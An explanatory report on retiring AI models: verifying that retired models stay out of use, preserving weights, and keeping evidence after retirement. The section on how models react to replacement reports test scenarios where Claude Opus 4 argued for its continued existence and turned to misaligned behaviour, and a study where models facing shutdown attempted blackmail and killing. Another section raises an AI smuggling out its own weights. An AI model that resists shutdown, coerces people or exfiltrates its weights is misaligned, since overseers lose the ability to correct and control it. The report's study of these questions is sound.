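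The system depends on cheaters wanting to stay hidden. As with destruction orders, the threat of detection deters a cheater only if the likely losses outweigh the gain. A state that no longer cared about being caught could disconnect the taps, though the verifier would know immediately.

Ambiguous results are harder to handle. If a rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have used a retired model, entered the wrong settings or had a hardware fault. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy an agreement, but excusing every mismatch would let cheaters blame errors. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating mismatches to be worked out. The IAEA's handling of anomalies at Fukushima would be a reasonable model. Inspectors there recorded that they could not reach a conclusion, added other checks and kept the case open until they could verify the material. This approach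 may be harder to apply to computers, because a fault may leave nothing to examine, whereas inspectors can return to a fuel assembly years later.

### Accounting for computing time

Compute accounting examines the use of chips instead of traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets a verifier check it, partly by rerunning some of the work. The data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

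The method is much better at ruling out training than at ruling out running a retired model. A cluster of 1,000 chips provides 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator can account for 98 percent of them, leaving 14,400 unexplained. Repeating the million chip-day training run with only the unexplained hours would take well over a century. But a model that needs eight chips uses only 5,760 chip-hours a month, so the operator could run two copies around the clock within the unexplained hours.

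The operator would have to account for more than 99.2 percent of the cluster's time to rule out even one copy, or more than 99.992 percent at a site with 100,000 chips. Normal faults and idle periods would probably take up more than the remaining time, so a verifier would also need taps or reruns.

Power meters and other sensors can help check the total, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements like power use could reliably reveal what a determined state was running. They are more hopeful about limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a connection to the outside that is fast enough for answering text requests and too slow for joining a larger training run efficiently. This limit would make it harder to retrain a destroyed model, but an archived model already inside the group would run normally.

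Chips built only for inference would not stop a retired system from running again. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that the market for inference-specialised chips has grown since 2024, although a determined state might still find ways to train on them. MIRI would prefer chips designed specifically to prevent training. Those chips would be useful in a treaty against new models, but they would still be well suited to running a model that already exists.

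The last resort is to switch the chips off. Barnett suggests that if states didn't trust any of the monitoring, they could power down or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This is easy to understand and needs no access to anyone's code, but it stops all the useful work the chips could be doing. Someone also has to keep watching the chips, because an operator could turn them back on in minutes.

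### Which checks are ready

Most of these methods are still designs or prototypes. The table combines estimates from several proposals.

| Check | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Could begin almost at once, if states allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Need little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
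| Powering chips down | Possible now, at a high economic cost | Barnett |
| Network taps | Cankaya wants to build them from existing parts, but the analysis is unproven | Cankaya |
| Rerunning sampled work | Needs computers that both sides can rely on | Scher and Thiergart |
| A secure monitoring processor beside each AI chip | Less than two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
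| Security features inside AI chips | Unsolved problems, and insecure chips may need replacing | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), drawing on 18 expert interviews. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence work. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, but they expect that states could get around the technical ones for now. They also note that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

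Their proposals are also for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips used for several months. That covers training a leading model and releasing it to millions of people. Running a retired model on eight chips would be far below this scale. An engineer who knew about it might still report it, so the human layers may be more useful here than the technical ones.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, with training methods improving rapidly and armies and intelligence agencies using AI. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years. If an army said it had retired a model installed in its drones, a rival would have little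 chance of confirming it.

Cankaya aims for a system that states could add to existing data centres faster, within weeks or months, and for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets in a working draft, and Cankaya says the draft's analysis of possible attacks needs more work. One concern is that a state could build a replica of the monitoring system and practise defeating it in secret. Barnett likewise writes that monitoring must get past prototypes and demonstrations before it can withstand an attack by a government.

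More access can partly make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace more advanced methods. At Fukushima the IAEA did the reverse, using cameras and detectors where people couldn't go. If a state refuses both inspectors and monitoring equipment, the verifier can only observe from outside the site, as the IAEA has had to do at Yongbyon.

### Where the comparison with a reactor fails

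When inspectors watch a reactor core leave a plant, they know that it is no longer there, and building another would take years of visible work. Moving the material to a known place is half of the nuclear procedure. Doing the same with a model shows only where one copy is, because a model can be copied and sent electronically.

The verifier therefore has to rely more on the equipment, where the comparison with reactors is also weak. A power reactor has few other uses, so a country that is closing one has little reason to keep it in working order. An AI developer usually retires a model because it wants the same chips for a newer one. A data centre that could not run the old model probably could not run its replacement either. Companies would therefore be unlikely to agree to make their equipment inoperable, and few commercial models would count as decommissioned under the IAEA's definitions.

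The nuclear procedure fits better when an operator is closing a whole data centre. Inspectors could account for the storage, watch the chips leave and confirm that the building no longer has the power or cooling to run a large cluster. They would still need to know where the chips went, since the new owner could use them to run the same model.

Parts of the procedure are useful even when the chips stay in service. An operator could keep a description of every cluster able to run the retired model and update it whenever the hardware changed, as a country does with a reactor's design information. The verifier could also look for one component that the system needs to run and the operator can't quickly replace, as proposed for Fukushima. For a model whose only copy is encrypted, that component might be the decryption key.

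For models that run on the same chips as other models, the chemical weapons regime is a better guide, because its inspectors regularly visit equipment that the owners will keep using. It also has a list of chemicals to look for, much as an AI verifier would have a list of approved models. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has an established inspectorate and nearly universal membership, and no comparable body exists for AI.

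Nuclear inspectors stop routine visits once a plant can no longer operate. Monitoring for a retired model has no such natural end while the model's owner still has chips. It would make sense to stop monitoring when equally capable models are freely available, because watching one company's chips would then achieve little.

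## Keeping the weights of retired models

Any surviving copy of a retired model's weights is a problem for a verifier who wants the model to stay out of use. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models, so someone checking that promise needs to find an intact copy rather than rule one out.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) covers every model the company has released publicly and every model it deploys "for significant internal use" from then on. Anthropic has committed to keeping their weights for at least as long as the company exists.

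The promise doesn't cover unreleased checkpoints that staff never put to significant internal use, and Anthropic doesn't define "significant". Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so it was not an ordinary public release, though it would probably qualify through internal use. The promise covers only weights, and Anthropic doesn't mention the serving code and suitable chips needed to run them again.

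Anthropic also promised to produce a post-deployment report on each model it deprecates. In one or more sessions, staff interview the model about its development and use, record its answers, and take particular care to ask about its preferences for future models. The company stores the transcripts and its own analysis alongside the weights.

Anthropic did not commit to acting on a model's preferences, publishing the reports or keeping any retired model available. It says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number offered. It is exploring whether to keep some models available to the public after retirement, and whether to give past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests".

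### The retirement interviews

Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, the popular name for a version of Sonnet 3.5 that was due to retire in October 2025. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and a help page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. The page suggests that users ask Claude to review conversations they liked and write instructions for itself based on them.

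Some people who talk to these models often did not believe the neutral answers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) collects their reactions. One is from Janus, the pseudonymous co-founder of Anima Labs, a research institute that campaigns for preserving models. Janus argued that Sonnet 3.6 tends to avoid confusing or uncomfortable subjects. In Janus's experience, it develops strong preferences for continuing only after it has formed an active relationship, usually with one person. Another commenter wanted outside interviewers because recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz doubts that either setting reveals the "real" model and would combine many conversations from both.

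Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic announced its retirement on 30 June 2025, before making its deprecation commitments, and retired it on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* quotes the model as being "at peace" with its retirement and hoping that its "spark" would endure in future models. The model also expressed a wish to share its thoughts outside conversations with users, and it agreed when Anthropic suggested a blog.

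The result was a newsletter called Claude's Corner, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays but don't edit them, and Anthropic says it would need a strong reason to veto one. The company acknowledges that the interview setting and a model's trust in the company can bias the model's answers.

Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to all paying claude.ai users and to API customers who apply. Its end state is therefore restricted access, although Anthropic calls it retired. The company chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers liked its character, and it did not commit to treating other models the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes Opus 3 as a special case.

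Under its schedule, Anthropic had retired seven more models by the end of November 2026: Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 in February, Haiku 3 in April, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June, Opus 4.1 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in November. If the company has kept its promises, it still has the weights of all seven and a report on each.

### Retired models at other companies

When Anthropic made its promise, Mowshowitz wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's and Google's retirement schedules list when a model will shut down and what will happen to customers' requests, but this doesn't show whether the company keeps the weights. OpenAI evidently still had GPT-4o's weights when it brought the model back to ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean it has promised to keep them.

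A developer can also preserve a model by publishing its weights. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the date when OpenAI will retire whisper-1, a speech-to-text model, from its API. OpenAI published the weights of its Whisper models in 2022, so other people already hold copies.

Several people urged Anthropic to publish its old models too. Mowshowitz considers this unreasonable because the weights would reveal trade secrets. Even Janus, who wants the models to remain in use, is unsure that developers should publish all of them, and reports that Opus 3 itself worries about people making corrupted versions of it. Publishing a model would also make it impossible to delete later.

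### Reasons to keep the weights

Research is the least controversial reason to keep old weights. Scientists who want to know how models have changed need the old ones for comparison. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismissed half of Anthropic's reasons as "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving weights. However, an archive is only useful to people who can run the model, so outside researchers gain nothing from it until Anthropic gives them access.

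A company that keeps the weights can also restore an old model quickly if its replacement turns out to have a serious fault. This matters most in the first weeks or months. After that, most customers will have adapted their software to the new model, and the old one will lack later safety improvements.

Users attached to a model have a longer-lasting interest in its return. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* (2025) accepts the commercial case for keeping old models, but calls the attachment to GPT-4o misguided because the model flattered its users and risked reinforcing their misconceptions. If a model has these faults, a company might reasonably decide not to bring it back even though people miss it.

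Other critics think that storing the weights does too little. Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that companies should avoid retiring models at all. An archive makes it possible to run a model again but doesn't mean that anyone will, and in the meantime the model's relationships with users end. They also dispute the cost argument, since demand for an old model usually falls and the company needs less capacity to serve it.

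Mowshowitz replies that keeping a model available costs money even when few people use it. Engineers have to keep it compatible with the company's systems, and the company must either leave chips idle between requests or make users wait while the model loads. He would still keep the main releases available, perhaps at a higher price and with slower service.

The most speculative reason for keeping the weights is that models might have interests of their own. If they do, deleting one could be an irreversible wrong, while storing it costs little. Willison objects that a current model is "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" which companies copy and shut down a billion times a day. Häggström leaves open whether AI can be sentient, but thinks the possibility justifies some precaution. Precaution may not favor storage, though, because a future owner could run the model in ways that harm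 it.

### How models react to replacement

Anthropic's remaining reason is safety. It describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 learned that the company might take it offline and replace it. The model argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left no other option. Häggström cites a related Anthropic study in which models from several companies, facing shutdown in simulations, attempted blackmail and killing.

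These scenarios show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, where it usually has other options. Anthropic reasons that a model will have less reason to resist retirement if it expects the company to keep its weights. This could work only if the model believes the promise, and only to the extent that its objection is to being erased. Opus 4 objected more strongly to a successor with different values, and keeping its weights would not address that objection.

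Häggström rejects the approach on principle. He argues that if people adopt a policy because the alternative might provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, they should not have built and deployed that AI. Mowshowitz thinks future models will learn how companies treated earlier ones and act accordingly, so companies should establish a record of cooperation now. Both could be right, since a company that has already deployed such a model still has to decide how to retire it.

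Anima Labs has the largest collection of evidence on models' attitudes. Its Still Alive archive contains 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own deprecation, an average of 45 per model. The institute used interviewers with very different dispositions and published the transcripts. It also analysed text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage) and used probes to look for patterns in the models' internal activity. It reports that all current Claude models prefer to continue and are averse to ending, regardless of the interviewer.

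On 20 November 2026, Starlight added in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer Claude models object significantly less than older ones. Starlight wrote the essay for Anima Labs but published it unfinished and without the founders' review. The two findings are compatible if the newer models still object, but more mildly. Both depend on models' answers to questions about ending, which may differ from what the models would do to prevent it.

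There are several possible explanations for the change:

- **Adaptation.** Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, in ways that damage them.
- **Training.** Anthropic said in 2025 that part of the solution was to train models to see retirement more positively, so calmer answers may be the intended result. The training may not go very deep, however. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026) suspects that "low-level patches and shallow methods" contributed to problems with that model's welfare.
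- **The setting.** In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* (2026), Mowshowitz warns that the circumstances of a conversation strongly affect how models describe their inner lives. The same interview could therefore bring out a different side of a newer model.
- **Recognising the test.** OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test one generation finds realistic may look artificial to the next. This could bias results in either direction. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about tests heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.
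- **The promise itself.** Models trained since November 2025 may have read that Anthropic keeps their weights, which would give them less to object to.

Researchers could test the last explanation by telling a model in some interviews that the company will keep its weights, and in others that the company will erase them. If the model objected only in the second case, the promise would probably be having an effect. It would be harder to find out whether training had changed a model's motives or only its answers, because researchers would need scenarios in which the model could resist and which it didn't recognise as tests.

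### Reasons to destroy the weights

Häggström makes the main argument against Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models. Developers test models before release, but they often discover new abilities months later, and a capable model might hide some during testing. Suppose a company finds that a model already in service can help people build biological weapons. It could withdraw the model immediately, but as long as it kept the weights, an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case and, because the case is plausible, should not have made it.

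However, the dangerous model is also the one researchers most need to examine to understand what went wrong. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping it for a limited time in a high-security facility with no network connection, then deleting it permanently. This would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it, and deleting the model would not recover a copy that someone had already stolen.

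Because open models usually catch up, a company could protect a retired model most heavily in its first year or two. A model with a rare and dangerous skill might need protection for much longer.

Storing the weights is cheap, and Anthropic calls its promise to keep them "a small and low-cost first step". Protecting them from theft costs more, particularly theft by a government, and the archive keeps growing. Anthropic released seven Opus models in about fifteen months, according to *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026). But the company has to protect its current models anyway, and these are normally more attractive to thieves, so the extra cost of guarding the old ones should be modest if they can share the same defences.

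### Deletion clauses in safety frameworks

A company's safety framework sets out what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force when the company made its preservation promise, contained two last resorts. Anthropic would withdraw a model it could not make safe enough to offer and substitute a less capable one, and it would delete weights it could not protect well enough. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a clause from 2025 may no longer apply.

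A developer that promises to keep a model's weights can still withdraw the model from use, but it can't delete the weights. In its November announcement, Anthropic did not explain which commitment would take priority. The Decoder reported that the company repeated the preservation promise in Claude's constitution, its description of how Claude should think and behave. The January 2026 version allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, and might also allow one for an urgent security risk.

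Of the two last resorts, withdrawing a model is also easier to correct than deleting it if the decision proves to be a mistake. After the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both models off and later restored them, which it could not have done if it had deleted them. A company has good reason to withdraw a model first and delete it only if it can't secure the weights.

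### How to verify a promise to preserve

An owner can prove that it kept a model's weights by producing one intact copy. Proving that it deleted them is harder, because it must show that not even one hidden copy remains.

The checks should begin before the model retires. An auditor runs the stored weights and the public service on the same questions, confirms that they behave alike, and saves the answers. The company then publishes a hash of the stored weights. Without the auditor's comparison, the company could publish the hash of a different model and nobody would know.

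A published hash identifies the file the company has to keep, but it doesn't prove that the company still has it. To check, the auditor has to return and hash the file again, which takes about 17 minutes for a 1-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second.

A company could also prove remotely that it still has the file, by using a structure called a Merkle tree. The steps are:

1. The company divides the file into blocks and computes a hash of each.
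2. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one remains. It publishes this final hash.
3. At each later check, the auditor picks some blocks at random.
4. The company sends those blocks and the few other hashes needed to recompute the final one. If the result matches the published hash, the blocks are genuine.

The formula for the random checks on network traffic also gives the chance of finding a bad block. With 1 percent of the blocks missing, 300 checks would reveal the loss 95 percent of the time. If the blocks are 1 megabyte each, the auditor sees 300 megabytes, or 0.03 percent of a 1-terabyte model. The auditor should choose new blocks each time. Repeated checks would gradually reveal more of the weights, so the auditor should keep the blocks confidential. Sampling will usually miss a single damaged block, so an occasional hash of the whole file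 is necessary.

A company that promises to keep two copies of a model's weights in different places needs to show both at the same time. Otherwise it could use one file to pass the checks for both locations, and a fire could destroy the only copy.

Even if the file is intact, the company may be unable to run it because chips and software change. After ten years, the original serving code may not work on any machine the company still owns. A restoration test checks whether the archived model still works. The company loads the model, the auditor asks it the saved questions, and they compare the new answers with the old ones. The answers may not match word for word on different chips, so the auditor should compare many of them statistically. Repeating the test every year, and before the company scraps old hardware, would reveal problems while staff could still fix them.

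| Check | What it shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the public service before retirement | The stored file is the model that customers used | Whether the company keeps it afterwards |
| Published hash | Which file the company has to keep | Whether the file still exists |
| Random block checks | The company still has nearly all of the file | Small losses, and whether the model runs |
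| Restoration test | The company can still run the model | Whether it will be able to next year |
| Copy with a custodian | The model can survive the loss of the company's copy | Whether the custodian is secure and will last |

### If the company fails

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does, which Mowshowitz identifies as a risk. He suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if the company fails before they are safe to release. In a bankruptcy, the weights could be among the company's most valuable assets, and a buyer might not consider itself bound by an announcement on the previous owner's website. It is also unclear how the promise would apply after a merger, when Anthropic might exist only as a brand.

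A custodian could hold a second copy under a contract that takes effect if the company closes, changes owners or stops passing its restoration tests. The custodian needs the weights and serving code in advance, since a failing company may not have the staff or money to hand them over. Software buyers use a similar arrangement, called escrow, for the source code of programs they depend on. A court could also use escrow to preserve a model as evidence.

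The custodian also needs its own income. If storage, security and an annual test cost $10,000 a year per model, a fund earning 4 percent above inflation would need $250,000 for each one. The cost could be much higher for a model that governments might try to steal.

The company can stop the custodian from using the model by encrypting the copy and dividing the key among, say, five trustees so that any three can reconstruct it. The weights would then be sealed, in the sense used earlier. No two trustees could open the archive alone, and it could still be opened if any two shares of the key were lost.

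The groups Anima Labs and Upward Spiral have offered to help set up a foundation to preserve models, according to Tessera and Janus. Anima Labs would be unlikely to delete a model secretly, but it also wants people to be able to use old models. So a developer concerned about trade secrets might prefer a custodian that takes no position on access, such as a national archive.

Each additional copy gives thieves another target and makes an emergency deletion harder to complete. The company and the custodian should therefore agree in advance who can order the second copy destroyed, and on what evidence.

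## Records and effects that outlast the system

Once a company retires a model, people outside the company usually can't run it, even if the company has archived the weights. They have to rely on evidence such as documents, logs and the decisions the model contributed to. This evidence can settle some disputes, but others can't be settled without running the model again.

### What nobody outside can test any more

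An investigator can test why a model refused an application by changing one detail, resubmitting it and seeing whether the answer changes. Once the model is no longer available, the investigator may have only the reason it wrote at the time. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) examined tests in which language models approved or declined 50 cases, three times each. For two Llama models, the text of the reasons changed between runs in 40 percent of the model-case pairs, while the decision changed in only 2 percent. Some of the reasons may have changed only in wording. Even so, Ku and Siddiqui advise treating such a reason as text the model generated, not as proof of how it decided.

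It also becomes hard to tell whether a reported failure would happen again. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine an AI assistant at a financial firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the weights and training data, and the firm can examine its prompts and logs. The regulator has little more than the harmful answers, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can no longer tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its inputs.

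| Evidence | When it is usually lost | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory during a request | Within or between requests | Whoever runs the chips |
| The full prompt, with any retrieved documents | When the request ends, unless someone logs it | The firm using the model |
| Logs of requests and actions | When the retention period ends | The firm and the provider |
| The document store the model searched | Gradually, as staff change it | The firm |
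| Weights and training data | When the developer erases them | The developer |

The longest-lasting evidence is therefore often the hardest for an injured person to obtain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped record, verifiable by outsiders, of the exact model, settings and documents behind each answer. The record would identify the right model but wouldn't keep it available.

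Retirement also affects published results. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini asked four models in September 2025 whether to invest in a startup, changing only the founder's name and university. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the DeepSeek model was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths as large.

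The replacement models also favoured these founders, but by different amounts, so the original audit was still right about the direction of the bias but not its size. This matters in New York City, where employers can rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year. Facchini can't be sure why GPT-4.1 changed, partly because the 2025 test didn't log which model the provider reported using. OpenAI plans to retire that version on 14 January 2027, and outsiders won't be able to investigate after that.

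Academic publishing is slow compared with model lifespans. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 research records, describes a paper that appeared three days after acceptance, when the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old. Ku and Siddiqui report a median of 16.4 months from release to retirement for 22 models from three providers. If the paper's newest model lasted that long, other researchers would have about seven months to repeat the tests on it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) notes that the threat to reproducibility depends on how open a model is. For example, the weights of Facchini's DeepSeek model are public, so anyone with enough chips can still test it.

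### Contesting a decision a year later

Suppose a bank in the EU puts a lending system into service in January 2028. The system sends each application to a hosted language model, which recommends approval or refusal. In March the bank refuses a loan to a woman who had spent three years caring for a parent. The provider retires the model in June, and the bank switches to the replacement model. In June 2029 the woman hears that the bank refused other carers too, and complains that the system penalized her for the gap in her career.

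The table adapts Ku and Siddiqui's classification of claims to her case.

| Question | Evidence needed | Position in June 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank refuse her on the model's advice? | An intact decision record | Answerable if the bank kept the record |
| What did the model receive? | The full prompt, instructions and settings | Unknown if the bank deleted its logs after six months |
| What was the system meant to consider? | Technical documentation | Answerable, since the bank must keep it until 2038 |
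| Would the model have approved her without the gap? | The model itself, or a test made before it retired | Not answerable |

While the model was running, the bank could have submitted her application with the gap and without it. One pair of answers wouldn't have been enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. If it gives the same decision in all n runs, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for how often it would decide otherwise is

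3.84 / (n + 3.84)

After 30 identical answers, the true rate of differing answers could still be as high as 11 percent. Lowering that upper limit below 2.4 percent takes 157 identical answers. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, which may be false if the provider's servers reuse stored work.

The bank might offer to run her application through the replacement model instead. Ku and Siddiqui compared the decisions of Llama 3.3 70B on 50 cases with those of GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends as a replacement. GPT-OSS 120B reversed 19 of the decisions (38 percent), 18 of them from approval to refusal. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from 26 to 52 percent. They planned the comparison after the data existed, and the two models had run with different settings, which may explain some of the reversals. But the gap is large enough that the bank shouldn't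 present the new model's answer as the old one's.

If the bank kept its past decisions, she could still have an expert compare refusal rates for similar applicants with and without career gaps. This might reveal a pattern, though not what decided her own case. She could also argue that the bank should have kept more records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a review of court cases, lists the retention of model versions and logs as a point that parties dispute.

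### The evaluator that disappears

Ku and Siddiqui call a model that contributes to such decisions an "evaluator". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some questions about a decision can be answered only by testing the evaluator.
2. The provider chooses when to retire it, often within two years of release.
3. Record-keeping laws may require documents for much longer, but they don't require anyone to keep the evaluator usable.
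4. A reviewer may therefore have a complete file on a decision and no way to test it.
5. Organisations that rely on a model should collect the evidence they may need while it is still running.

The first premise applies less to systems that follow written rules, because a good record may be enough to repeat their decisions by hand. The second rests on a small sample, but the main providers' retirement schedules support it. A company that has kept the weights, as Anthropic has promised to, could let a court test the model, so the problem in such cases is getting access to it.

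Ku and Siddiqui propose that organisations prepare a preservation package for important decisions. It would contain the prompt, the model version and settings, the policies in force, hashes of the files, and the raw results of any tests. It would also list the questions nobody had tested. Anyone claiming independent verification would need a signature from a verifier that the organisation doesn't control.

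The package is optional and can't be used to answer questions that nobody anticipated. In the loan case, the bank would have had to think of testing career gaps before June 2028.

### Holding models in escrow as evidence

If a third party held a working copy of the model, people could ask new questions after its retirement. Siddiqui argued for this in an earlier paper, *The Retiring Witness*, and called it "evidentiary model escrow". The arrangement needs a custodian, rules on who may run the model, and money.

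Courts already have a similar procedure for software. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* applies when the parties to a case can't agree on their own procedure. The owner puts a single copy of the code on a password-protected, stand-alone computer, which an independent escrow agent holds. If the parties can't agree on an agent, each proposes candidates and the court chooses. The parties share the costs, and the owner gets notice before anyone inspects the code.

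This procedure would need two changes for AI models. It starts once there is a lawsuit, but a model may have been retired before anyone knows they have a claim, so the developer would have to deposit the model at or before retirement. A stand-alone computer is also too small for a large model, so the custodian would need access to a secure server with suitable chips.

Commercial escrow firms are possible custodians. Codekeeper's *EU AI Act* page already advertises "AI escrow", but that service is meant to help businesses recover if a supplier fails. A custodian of evidence would have to be independent of both the developer and the customer, and would have to record everyone who handled the files. A public laboratory or national archive might more easily win both sides' trust.

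The custodian's own staff should probably run the model when a court or regulator orders it. Each side could submit prompts and receive the answers without getting the weights. This should reduce developers' objections about trade secrets, which *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* lists among the reasons companies give for resisting disclosure. The deposit would have to include the weights, serving code and filters, and the bank would still have to supply the original prompt.

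Storage is cheap. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backup copies. At that rate, ten years would cost about $3,300. If a server able to run the model rents for $40 an hour, a two-day test would add about $1,900. Security and expert staff would cost considerably more, and dividing the bill as Delaware does could deter someone contesting a single loan. Charging developers a fee for each deposit would be fairer.

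*Proof of retention* recommends that the developer keep the only copy and pass regular remote checks like those described earlier. But passing these checks doesn't give anyone the right to run the model, and in a dispute about the model, the developer would be testing its own product. Escrow seems worth the extra risk of theft mainly for models used in decisions about people's money, jobs or freedom.

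### What the law says to keep and to delete

Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, quality-management records and the declaration that the system meets EU rules for ten years. The period starts when the system goes on the market or into service, and withdrawal doesn't shorten it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Neither article requires providers to keep the system's weights.

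These duties don't yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, enacted the postponement agreed in May. They will take effect about a month before the bank in the example starts using its system.

Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that signatories must keep reports of serious incidents for at least five years and detailed records of their safety work for at least ten.

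Some incidents come to light only after a system has been retired. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and makes no exception for systems they have since withdrawn. It also forbids them to alter a system during an investigation in a way that might affect later findings about the cause, unless they tell the authorities first. Article 26 requires an organisation using the system to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. If it can't reach the provider, perhaps because the company has closed, the reporting duty passes to the organisation.

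Data protection law, however, bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* explains that the purpose for holding the data usually ends when the system does. It advises operators to find personal data in logs, backups and test environments as well as in the training set. Before deleting anything, the operator should check for legal holds and unanswered requests from the people concerned.

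An operator can avoid much of the conflict by sorting the material instead of keeping or deleting everything together.

| Material | Personal data | Reasonable handling |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents and test reports | Usually little | Remove names where possible and keep for ten years |
| Logs and individual decisions | A great deal | Restrict access, keep for the legal minimum and while claims are likely, then delete |
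| Training data | Often | Delete unless a law or dispute requires it, but keep a description |
| Weights | Possibly, if the model memorised some | Check for memorised data and restrict access |
| Record of what was deleted, when and by whom | Little | Keep with the technical documents |

EU law also lets an organisation refuse to erase data that another law requires it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims. A bank that has received a complaint can therefore keep the complainant's file.

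The difficulty is with complaints that nobody has made yet. If the bank deletes all its logs after six months, it protects thousands of customers' privacy but also destroys the evidence the refused applicant will want a year later. The bank could instead give each refused applicant a copy of what the model received and keep only a hash of it. If she complained, the bank could use the hash to check that her copy was genuine. But she would have to keep the file, and the bank might object to revealing its instructions to the model.

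Escrow raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model that has memorised personal data might be hard to keep for years in case someone sues, and a destruction order would normally rule out keeping it.

### AI debris

Some effects of a withdrawn system don't depend on any file. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, June 2026) uses its title term for whatever remains in an organisation and continues to influence its decisions, abilities or reputation. For example, staff may go on sorting people into categories that the system invented. Frimpong describes six types of debris, each with a question an auditor could try to answer.

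| Type | Question for an auditor | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? | Surveys, falling use of services |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? | A named officer, unresolved complaints |
| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without the system? | Skills assessments, error rates |
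| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Tracing where entries came from |
| Procedural | Do working procedures still assume the system's outputs? | Procedures before and after withdrawal |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? | Complaints, compensation files |

Frimpong discusses an experimental recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned. The tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Nobody has published evidence of how three years of exposure to its scores affected Amazon's recruiters, and Frimpong says any lasting influence is an inference.

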